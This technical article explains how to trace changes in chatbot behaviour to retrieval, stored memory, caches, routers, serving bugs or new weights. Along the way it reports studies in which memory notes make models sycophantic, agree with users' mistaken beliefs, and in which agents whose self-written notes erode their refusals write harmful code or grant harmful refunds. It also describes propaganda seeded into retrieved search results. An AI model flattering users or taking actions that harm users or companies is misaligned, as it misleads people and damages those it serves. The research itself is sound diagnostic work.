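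Removing a page may not change the answer even if the page supports it. This can happen when several pages contain the same claim, so the developer has to remove all the copies together to see an effect. Overlapping instructions in a prompt cause the same problem. It can also happen when the fact is in the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page about an old version of pandas, a data-analysis tool. The page supports the answer, but it may get a low score because the model could have answered without it.

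One study compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the same passages before and after training the model on the relevant knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. None of the methods could reliably identify whether the knowledge came from the context or the weights. A low attribution score can therefore correctly indicate that a passage made no difference to an answer, but it doesn't show that the passage was irrelevant.

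### Replacing a fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test more directly whether an answer comes from the context or the weights. They change a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a year, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false year, and relied on its weights if it still gives the original one.

They tested six open-weight models this way, with 800 questions each. The share of usable answers that came from the weights ranged from 1.2% in the smallest model to 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these answers still included a citation, about the same rate as answers that came from the passages. A citation is therefore weak evidence that retrieval produced the answer.

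Removing one passage at a time was only slightly better than chance at identifying which of the same answers came from the weights. Abbas and colleagues think this is because removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, while replacing a fact forces the model to choose between two answers.

The result depends on the replacement. When the researchers moved a date by 2–5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ignored the passages in 4.6% of cases. When they moved it by 120–200 years, the rate rose to 16.3%, probably because the new date was often absurd. A tester should choose a plausible replacement and change it everywhere, including in titles. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers left the titles unchanged and got rates roughly twice as high.

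Models usually answer from the text they are given rather than from what they learned in training. The same Qwen model could answer 220 of the questions without any passages, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them, or 87%. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a different method, found that models relied on the context in 87.1% of cases where either source would have been enough. A change in retrieval can therefore alter answers even to questions the model could already answer correctly.

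### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to separate training from retrieval without these tests. In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, 33% of the time. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

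United24 Media reports that NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false claims that a Russian fake news network had spread through its 150 sites. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "LLM grooming", which people have used for the network's tactic. It can mean planting false claims in training data or getting them into the search results that chatbots read. Only the first could change the weights. NewsGuard's summary mentions both search results and web crawlers, but describes the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". Sadeghi later defined grooming as an attempt to shape what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

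Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed a different explanation: data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search mostly returns poor ones. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through their ordinary web interfaces. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

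| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known false claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. They found such citations only for narrow questions, which fits the data-void explanation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. The breakdown in The Decoder does list debunked claims separately, but outsiders would need to see the answers to check how NewsGuard sorted them.

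The headline rates of 33% and 5% aren't directly comparable. Only five of the later study's 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and three were about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked. The studies also used different chatbots at different times.

Neither result shows that the propaganda had entered the weights. The citations point to retrieval, but only for some of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never cited a Pravda site. Its answers could have come from other web pages, from the weights or from guessing. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and "yes" always supported the false claim. The test therefore had the same weakness as the all-prime test of GPT-4, and should have included some obscure true claims.

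Training could also explain why the false claims are concentrated on narrow topics. If few reliable pages discuss a claim, the training data will also contain few of them, and the model could learn the false version for much the same reason that a search returns it.

Grooming and data voids can also work together. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that had spread widely and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Riddle argues that the two studies don't contradict each other, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research indicating that hostile states may have targeted data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely here, because the Pravda sites mostly translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media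 have covered the topic.

Two more runs of the same questions would help show where the false claims come from. In the first, the tester would turn search off and leave the system prompt empty, so any false claims that remained would have to come from the weights or from guessing. In the second, the tester would leave search on but block the Pravda sites. If the false claims disappeared, those sites had caused them. If the chatbot repeated the claims from other poor sources, a lack of good sources would be the better explanation.

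The answers can also improve without any training once fact-checkers have written about a claim. A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal test of two of NewsGuard's claims. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers. Two claims are too few to measure a trend, but the links suggest that retrieval helped.

### How stored memory changes answers

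Stored memory works much like retrieval, except that the system writes the documents itself. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide it into three steps. The system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant notes when the user returns, and adds them to the new context. The behaviour can change at each step:

- **Writing.** A new extraction model or prompt may keep different details, or the user may say something new.
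- **Recall.** Some systems search their notes for each question, while others insert everything. As the notes accumulate, new ones can push out old ones or contradict them.
- **Insertion.** The harness may present a note as background information or as something the model should act on.

A new model or system prompt usually reaches many people at once, but a change caused by the content of stored notes should affect users at different times and in different ways, because each user has different notes. To check for this, the user can ask the same question several times with memory on, several times with memory off, and several times from a fresh account. In Claude, search through past chats is separate from memory, so the user has to turn that off too. If the new behaviour appears only when memory is on, the notes are the likely cause.

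A fresh account may be on a different plan or in a different test group, so turning memory off in the original account gives a cleaner comparison. Developers can go further by saving dated copies of the notes and giving an old copy to today's model.

### Memory and agreement with the user

Bensal and colleagues measured how memory affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question with a known answer. The model received the question alone, the question with the full conversation, or the question with notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on moral questions were:

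| Text added to the question | Correct answers | Correct answers that switched to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 55.7% | 41.2% |

The last column counts only questions that the model had first answered correctly without any added text. The 1.0% in the first row is a rough estimate of how often answers switch by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar jump, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

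Mem0 added only about 47 tokens to each moral question, far less than the full conversation. Its notes keep the user's mistaken belief but can drop the assistant's objections to it, which seems to be the problem. When the assistant criticised the belief instead of supporting it, the rate barely changed with Mem0 (from 43.7% to 42.1%) but fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

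The conversations were synthetic, and each contained a mistake that led directly to one of the wrong answers, so everyday use would probably produce smaller effects. The comparison with the full conversation is still valuable, because testing only "memory on" and "memory off" wouldn't have let the developer tell whether the problem was the user's opinion or the way the system had summarised it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) uses the same two controls, no memory and the full context.

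*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 students, who spent two weeks using a chatbot for their ordinary queries, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave several models ten personal dilemmas, based on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

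| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with a memory profile of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

Some of this may come from how the harness presents the profile, because the researchers inserted it with a prompt that asked for personalised answers. When Bensal and colleagues varied the notes and the surrounding prompt separately, each raised sycophancy. A developer who finds that memory has changed an answer should therefore test the notes and the surrounding prompt each without the other.

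Unrelated text can also change a model's behavior. When Jain and colleagues gave the models long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini. A proper test of memory therefore compares the stored notes with irrelevant notes of the same length, as well as with no notes.

More flattering answers can come from stored memory or from a change to the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, became more flattering after an update in April 2025. But if the same snapshot flatters one user and not another, the notes stored about each user are worth checking.

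### Agents whose notes made them less safe

An agent can change its own behaviour by writing notes about its work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a programming agent built on an open-weight Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters. The agent worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these summaries in its context.

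| | Without notes | With notes | With notes and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The weights were the same in all three cases. Warning the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself restored only part of the lost safety. The comparison shows that adding the notes caused the change, but there was no control with irrelevant notes, so the effect could have come from the advice in the notes or from the longer context.

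In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of an agent's past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the histories, certain actions earned good feedback. The model then received a new request where the same action would harm the user or the company. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no unsafe responses without the histories, but with them, leading models chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this rate doesn't show how often ordinary notes cause harm.

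They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see how such a change develops, and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings.

From the outside, this collapse could look like a new model release. Shao and colleagues found the likely cause by reading the logs. A developer could test it by deleting the record of that refund and repeating the ten requests. If the agent becomes safe again, the record caused the collapse. If it doesn't, later notes may contain the same lesson, and the developer would have to restore the whole memory to its state before round 50.

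## Ruling out caches and the serving stack

If identical requests start to get different answers, the cause must be in the weights or in the serving stack, which includes caches, routers, sampling code and hardware. Customers can't inspect most of this, but failures in different parts tend to affect different people at different times, and a few simple tests can tell many of them apart.

### Prompt caches and response caches

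People often say "the cache" without saying whether they mean a prompt cache or a response cache, but only a response cache can return an old answer.

When a model reads a prompt, it calculates numbers for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to process later tokens. A prompt cache stores these numbers so that a later request with the same opening can skip that work. OpenAI says the model still processes any new text and generates a new response. *Prompt Caching 201* says OpenAI's cache works for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens and can reduce the delay before the first token by up to 80%.

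A new prompt can reuse a cached prompt only where their openings match exactly. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cached prompt that reads "The quick brown fox jumps". A new prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't reuse anything because its first word is different.

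This reuse shouldn't change the answer, because in chat models the numbers for each token don't depend on later tokens. However, when Gu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to an OpenAI embedding model, the unusually fast replies, which probably used the cache, differed from the normal ones by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number. They suspect the cache stores its numbers at lower precision. Like the rounding differences from batching, this could tip a near-tie between two tokens, but it shouldn't make a model noticeably better or worse on average.

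A response cache turns each request into a key, usually a short code calculated from the request's text and settings, and looks for a stored answer under that key. Each stored answer expires after a set time, which is five minutes in an example in OpenRouter's *Response caching*. The cached reply in that example reports zero tokens used but has a new ID, so a developer can't recognise a repeated answer by its ID.

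A semantic cache also returns stored answers to similar questions. It uses an embedding model to find the most similar earlier question and returns that question's answer if the similarity is above a threshold. A lower threshold saves more money but causes more mistakes. In a test on pairs of similar questions, *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about 10% of the answers returned at a threshold of 0.70 didn't properly answer the new question. A version with a threshold of 0.97 reduced this to 3%, but found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused.

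The error rate also depends on what users ask. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested a cache that chose its threshold from the first 10% of a stream of questions. The cache was meant to give wrong answers to no more than 1% of all questions. When the later questions came from new categories, the rate rose to 11–13%. A product with such a cache can get worse even though the model's weights and the cache's threshold haven't changed.

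### How to check for a cache

The best check is to bypass the cache and see whether the old behaviour disappears. Cloudflare's gateway, which can sit between a product and a model provider, lets developers skip the cache for a particular request. It also labels each reply HIT or MISS to show whether it came from the cache.

If there is no such option, the developer can add a harmless unique string, such as a random reference number, to each request. An exact-match response cache will then find no stored answer. A semantic cache may still return one, because a question with a short number added can be similar enough to the old question to match it.

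Putting the string at the end of a long prompt prevents an exact response match but leaves most of the prompt cache usable. Putting it at the beginning prevents both kinds of reuse, and may also send the request to a different server. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* explains that the company's service chooses a server using a code based on the start of the prompt, typically the first 256 tokens. If only a string at the beginning restores normal answers, the developer still has to work out whether the prompt cache or the server is faulty. The added text can itself affect the answer, so it's worth trying several strings.

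Identical answers to a repeated question are another sign of a response cache. At normal temperatures, ten long answers should differ in wording, so if all ten are the same, they probably came from a cache.

Response times are useful but less reliable. Gu and colleagues used them to audit 17 API providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, then sent one with the same opening and measured how long the first token took. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare 250 of these times with 250 times for completely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, customers in different organisations shared a cache, so one customer's request could speed up another's. At least five providers later made changes to protect privacy.

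DeepSeek's API reported cache hits during the same audit, but the researchers found no difference in its response times. A normal response time therefore doesn't rule out a cache. Timing also worked poorly with short prompts, which are quick to process even without a cache. Many APIs now report how many tokens came from the prompt cache, and OpenAI offers a tool that explains why an expected match failed. A response cache should be easier to detect by timing, because it can return a long answer almost at once.

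### How a cache can imitate learning

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its assistant. The old model answered 60% of questions correctly and the new one answers 80%. On the day of the switch, half of the questions still get stored answers from the old model. Over the next five weeks, these answers expire and the new model's answers replace them.

| Weeks since the switch | Share of old answers | Overall accuracy |
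|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 72% |
| 2 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 | 20% | 76% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% |
| 5 | 0% | 80% |

If s is the share of old answers, then

accuracy = s × 60% + (1 − s) × 80%

The weights haven't changed since the day of the switch, so the model has learned nothing in that time. The accuracy still rises steadily, as it might if the company were training the model on its users' questions.

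The example assumes that the stored answers are as accurate as the old model was, which is realistic for a cache that doesn't check its answers. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a semantic cache on difficult tasks where the live model was right 8–38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's answers were wrong, about the same as the live model's error rate. The example also assumes that the cached questions are no easier than the others. If common questions are easier, more than 60% of the old answers will be correct and the rise will be smaller.

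A response cache can produce such a slow rise only if it holds long-lived entries, such as the curated answers that *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes as hard to update. If entries expire after five minutes, all the old answers are gone within five minutes of the switch. A cache also can't produce the slow rise if its key includes the model's name and the new model has a new name, because the software then can't find the old answers at all.

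A staged rollout produces the same curve. If the company sends half of the questions to the old model at first and reduces this share by ten percentage points a week, the same formula applies, with s as the old model's share. Someone who has only the weekly accuracy can't tell the two apart, or tell either from real training.

| Explanation | Accuracy when bypassing the cache | What one user gets |
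|---|---|---|
| Old answers expire | 80% from the first day | Old answers to some questions and new answers to others |
| Staged rollout by user | 70%, rising to 80% | A single jump from 60% to 80% |
| Weekly training of one model | 70%, rising to 80% | The same gradual rise as everyone else |

With 500 questions that bypass the cache on the first day, the standard error is about two points, which is easily small enough to tell 80% from 70%. To tell a rollout from training, an investigator needs either results for individual users or a log of which model answered each request. If the company randomly assigns requests, rather than users, to models, one person will get a mixture of models, and only the log will help.

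### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

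| Fault | Dates | Models | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September and complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | Mostly Anthropic's own; very few requests on Bedrock and Vertex AI |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August to 2 September; Opus only until 28 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API on TPUs |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's API on TPUs |

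**Misrouting.** From 5 August, Anthropic's router mistakenly sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a version that could read up to a million tokens at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18%.

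The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. This helps explain why users had such different experiences. If each message had a separate 16% chance of being misrouted, 83% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one misrouted message, but most would contain only one or two. If the first message determined the server for the whole conversation, 16% of messages would still be misrouted, but 16% of conversations would go wrong from start to finish and the other 84% would have no problem.

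About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because many people send hundreds of messages and any one of them could go to the wrong server.

**Corrupted probabilities.** On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

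The third problem, a compiler fault, began with an attempt to fix an older problem. Claude's sampling code picks each token from only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. For instance, probabilities of 0.4125 and 0.4130 both round to about 0.4121 in the 16-bit format, so they are tied, but in 32 bits the second is higher. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could disappear from the list.

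In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), Anthropic fixed the mismatch with new sampling code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in the approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

Losing the most likely token can have a large effect. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and the code drops the first, the other two come up 60% and 40% of the time. The second token is then chosen ten times as often, although the model's weights and scores are the same as before.

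This bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 but never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most likely tokens.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

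Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

The low rate of misrouting would also have made it hard to detect. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose their success rate fell from 70% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall success would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. A test that used only correctly configured servers would show no decline. Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, and has added a test for unexpected characters.

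Anthropic's early notices were also incomplete. A 9 September entry in its *Model output quality* (2025) described two bugs, neither of which affected Opus 4.1, and said the company was still investigating complaints about that model. The postmortem eight days later reported that Opus 4.1's probabilities had been corrupted in late August. Opus 4.1 users who took the first notice to mean they had imagined the problem would have been wrong.

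Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the misrouting shows that a fault can depend on traffic without anyone intending it. Someone who noticed worse answers during certain hours on 31 August would have had evidence of a problem, but not evidence that Anthropic was saving money.

### Routers that choose the model

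Some products choose a different model for each question. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. Users who had reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

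The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of the previous day, which made the model seem "way dumber". He also wrote that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). An improvement after that could have come from the repair, the adjustment or both. Altman didn't say how many questions went to the wrong model. *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (Axios, 2025) points out that grand promises make an ordinary release more disappointing, so the fault may not explain all the complaints.

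A router can also learn from data. OpenAI continuously trained the GPT-5 router on signals such as when users switched models and whether answers were correct. If the router gets better at recognising hard questions, ChatGPT's answers improve even if the weights of every language model behind it stay the same. The improvement then comes from learning in the router, not in the models that write the answers.

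Routing rules can also change. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system made this decision separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. After that change, a free user could have noticed worse answers to hard questions even if no model had changed.

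A user can test for a routing change by selecting a model by hand and repeating the question, and a developer can do so by calling a specific model through the API. If the selected model answers as well as before but the automatic setting doesn't, the router is probably responsible. Routing problems tend to affect some topics or levels of difficulty more than others, and may begin when a user reaches a usage limit.

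### Reduced precision

Providers can store the key-value states and the weights at reduced precision to save memory and computing time. Each rounding error is tiny, and short tests may show no difference.

These errors are more likely to matter in long answers. Suppose reduced precision adds a 0.01% chance of a serious mistake at each token. The chance of at least one such mistake would be about 1% in a 100-token answer and 86% in a 20,000-token answer. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a tester who suspects reduced precision should still include long reasoning tasks.

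Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends a difficult mathematics test because, it reports, long outputs reveal compression damage and faults in stored key-value states that short benchmarks miss. If a provider uses a compressed copy of the model only when its servers are busy, scores on this test should fall during busy hours and recover at night.

### Differences between hosts

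The same open weights can behave very differently when different companies host them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, created the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to compare hosts. It sends each host 4,000 requests and measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's official API, and whether the calls have the right format.

The first measure is an F1 score. If P is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and R is the share of the official API's tool calls that the host also made, then

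F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Moonshot also ran the official API against itself to measure the random variation. For the version of Kimi K2 released in September 2025, it scored 84% on average and never less than 82.7%. Moonshot therefore considers anything above 80% acceptable. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host | F1 score | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
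| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

A host can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Every call on Groq had the right format, but the model there often differed from the official API in whether it called a tool. Nebius made only 644 calls, compared with 1,274 on the official API, so its F1 score could not have exceeded about 67% even if every call had matched.

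These scores don't reveal the cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one large difference to its source. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and got only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on the official API. The investigation found three problems in the software:

- **A missing marker.** vLLM left out the text that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
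- **A badly converted message.** vLLM turned an empty message into a list, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** Some conversations contained tool IDs in an unusual format, which the model copied. vLLM then rejected the whole call. Moonshot's official API renames these IDs before the model reads them.

The engineer found the missing marker by building the full prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level endpoint that didn't use vLLM's template code. Most of the failures disappeared. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 with the same weights.

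Another 318 calls still had errors, often because the model tried to use a tool the request hadn't offered. The official API prevents this with software that blocks tokens for unavailable tools, but vLLM lacked that software. Moonshot's perfect score for format therefore reflects its serving software as well as the model.

Wrong settings are another common cause. Moonshot AI found that many of the strange benchmark results users reported came from unsuitable sampling settings, and its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in reasoning mode. However, the verifier treats Moonshot's own API as the standard, and Moonshot sells access to that API. A low F1 score shows that a host behaves differently from Moonshot's API, but not that its answers are less useful.

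For a developer, the practical risk is a change of host, the company that runs the model. A service such as OpenRouter can send requests for one model to several hosts, so the answers can change when it switches between them. The developer can specify the host in each request and compare the old and new hosts' answers to the same questions.

### Patterns that point to each cause

| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful test |
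|---|---|---|
| Response cache | Old answers to common questions and new answers to rare ones, until the entries expire | Bypass the cache |
| Staged rollout | Users or regions change on different dates and then stay changed | Send one request from several accounts and regions |
| Misrouting | Some conversations go wrong throughout, and the rate can change with traffic | Start many new conversations |
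| Hardware or compiler fault | One platform gets worse after a software update while others stay normal | Try the same snapshot on another platform |
| Model router | The change depends on the topic, difficulty or usage limit | Select the model by hand |
| Reduced precision | Long tasks suffer most, either all day or only in busy hours | Repeat long tasks at different times |
| Different host | Tool calls or formatting change on the day the host changes | Send the same requests to the old host |

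Comparing platforms is especially useful when a company offers the same snapshot on several of them. In the worst hour of the Claude incident, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, while the share on Bedrock never exceeded 0.18%. A developer who got poor answers only on Anthropic's API would have had good reason to suspect the servers before the model's weights.

The mix of live requests can change over the day, so a tester comparing scores by time of day should use the same questions at each hour and repeat them over several days. If the score still falls every afternoon and recovers at night, gradual learning is a very unlikely explanation, but the cause could be misrouting, lower reasoning effort or a compressed copy of the model.

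A difference between regions can mean that a rollout has reached only some of them or that they use different hardware. If the difference disappears once the rollout is complete, the hardware probably wasn't responsible. The provider may process a request in a different region from the one where the developer sent it, so it helps to record the server's location if the API reports it.

If the answers change on every platform at the same time and bypassing the caches makes no difference, a local fault is much less likely. The provider could still have deployed the same faulty software everywhere, but new weights become a serious possibility.

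## Testing whether the weights changed

Evidence of new weights can come from the model's outputs, the provider's disclosures, or a check on the machine that runs the model. Ordinary answers are weak evidence because a new system prompt can change them as much as new weights can. Exact token probabilities are more useful because some patterns in them depend on the weights, not the prompt.

### The output-subspace test

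Most language models finish their calculation in the same way. The earlier layers condense the whole context into a list of d numbers, written h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W h

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use the fact that h is much shorter than the list of logits. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they assume about 4,000 numbers in h and 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Across all prompts, the 100,000 logits can then vary in only about 4,000 independent ways, so every output lies in a small subspace determined by W.

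Suppose a tiny model has three tokens, h is a single number, and W = (1, 2, 3). One prompt gives h = 1 and another gives h = 2. Then the provider retrains the model, and W becomes (1, 2, 4).

| | Logits | Centred logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old W, first prompt | (1, 2, 3) | (−1, 0, 1) | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| Old W, new prompt | (2, 4, 6) | (−2, 0, 2) | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% |
| New W, first prompt | (1, 2, 4) | (−1.33, −0.33, 1.67) | 4.2%, 11.4%, 84.4% |

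The two changes affect the probabilities similarly, but the new prompt only moves the logits along the line through (1, 2, 3), while the new matrix moves them off it.

APIs report log probabilities, which differ from the logits by the same amount for every token. The tester can remove this difference by subtracting the average, which is called centring. With the old W, the centred logits are always a multiple of (−1, 0, 1). With the new W, the middle number is no longer zero, so the logits are off the line after centring too.

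With a real model, the test has four steps:

1. Collect the log probabilities of the whole vocabulary for somewhat more than d different prompts, and centre them.
2. Store these outputs as the columns of a matrix L.
3. Later, collect a new output ℓ and find the mixture x of stored outputs that comes closest to it, by minimising ‖Lx − ℓ‖.
4. Compare the remaining error with the error for outputs from the original period. If it is much larger, the new output has left the subspace.

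Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia 70M, a small open-weight model whose developers saved many versions during training. An output from the version saved at step 120,000 fitted only that version's subspace, and didn't fit those of the versions saved just before and after it.

The stored outputs can also be used to estimate d, because the number of linearly independent outputs stops growing once it reaches d. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this gave an upper bound of 4,600–4,650. The researchers guessed that d was actually 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. If d changes while the model name stays the same, the provider has almost certainly replaced the model.

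### What a change in the subspace means

Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible results like this:

| Observed change | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the subspace | No update |
| The logits but not the subspace | Hidden prompt change or partial fine-tuning |
| A low-rank change in the subspace | LoRA update |
| The subspace | Full fine-tuning |

The test's main weakness is in the second row. An output that changes but stays in the old subspace fits a new hidden prompt and an update below the final layer equally well. In the tiny model, suppose the layers below W multiply the prompt's value by a weight a to get h. If a is 1 and a hidden prompt doubles the value, the logits move from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 4, 6). They move to the same place if the prompt stays the same and training raises a to 2. A lower temperature can also have this effect if the API applies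 it before reporting the probabilities, because it multiplies all the logits by the same number.

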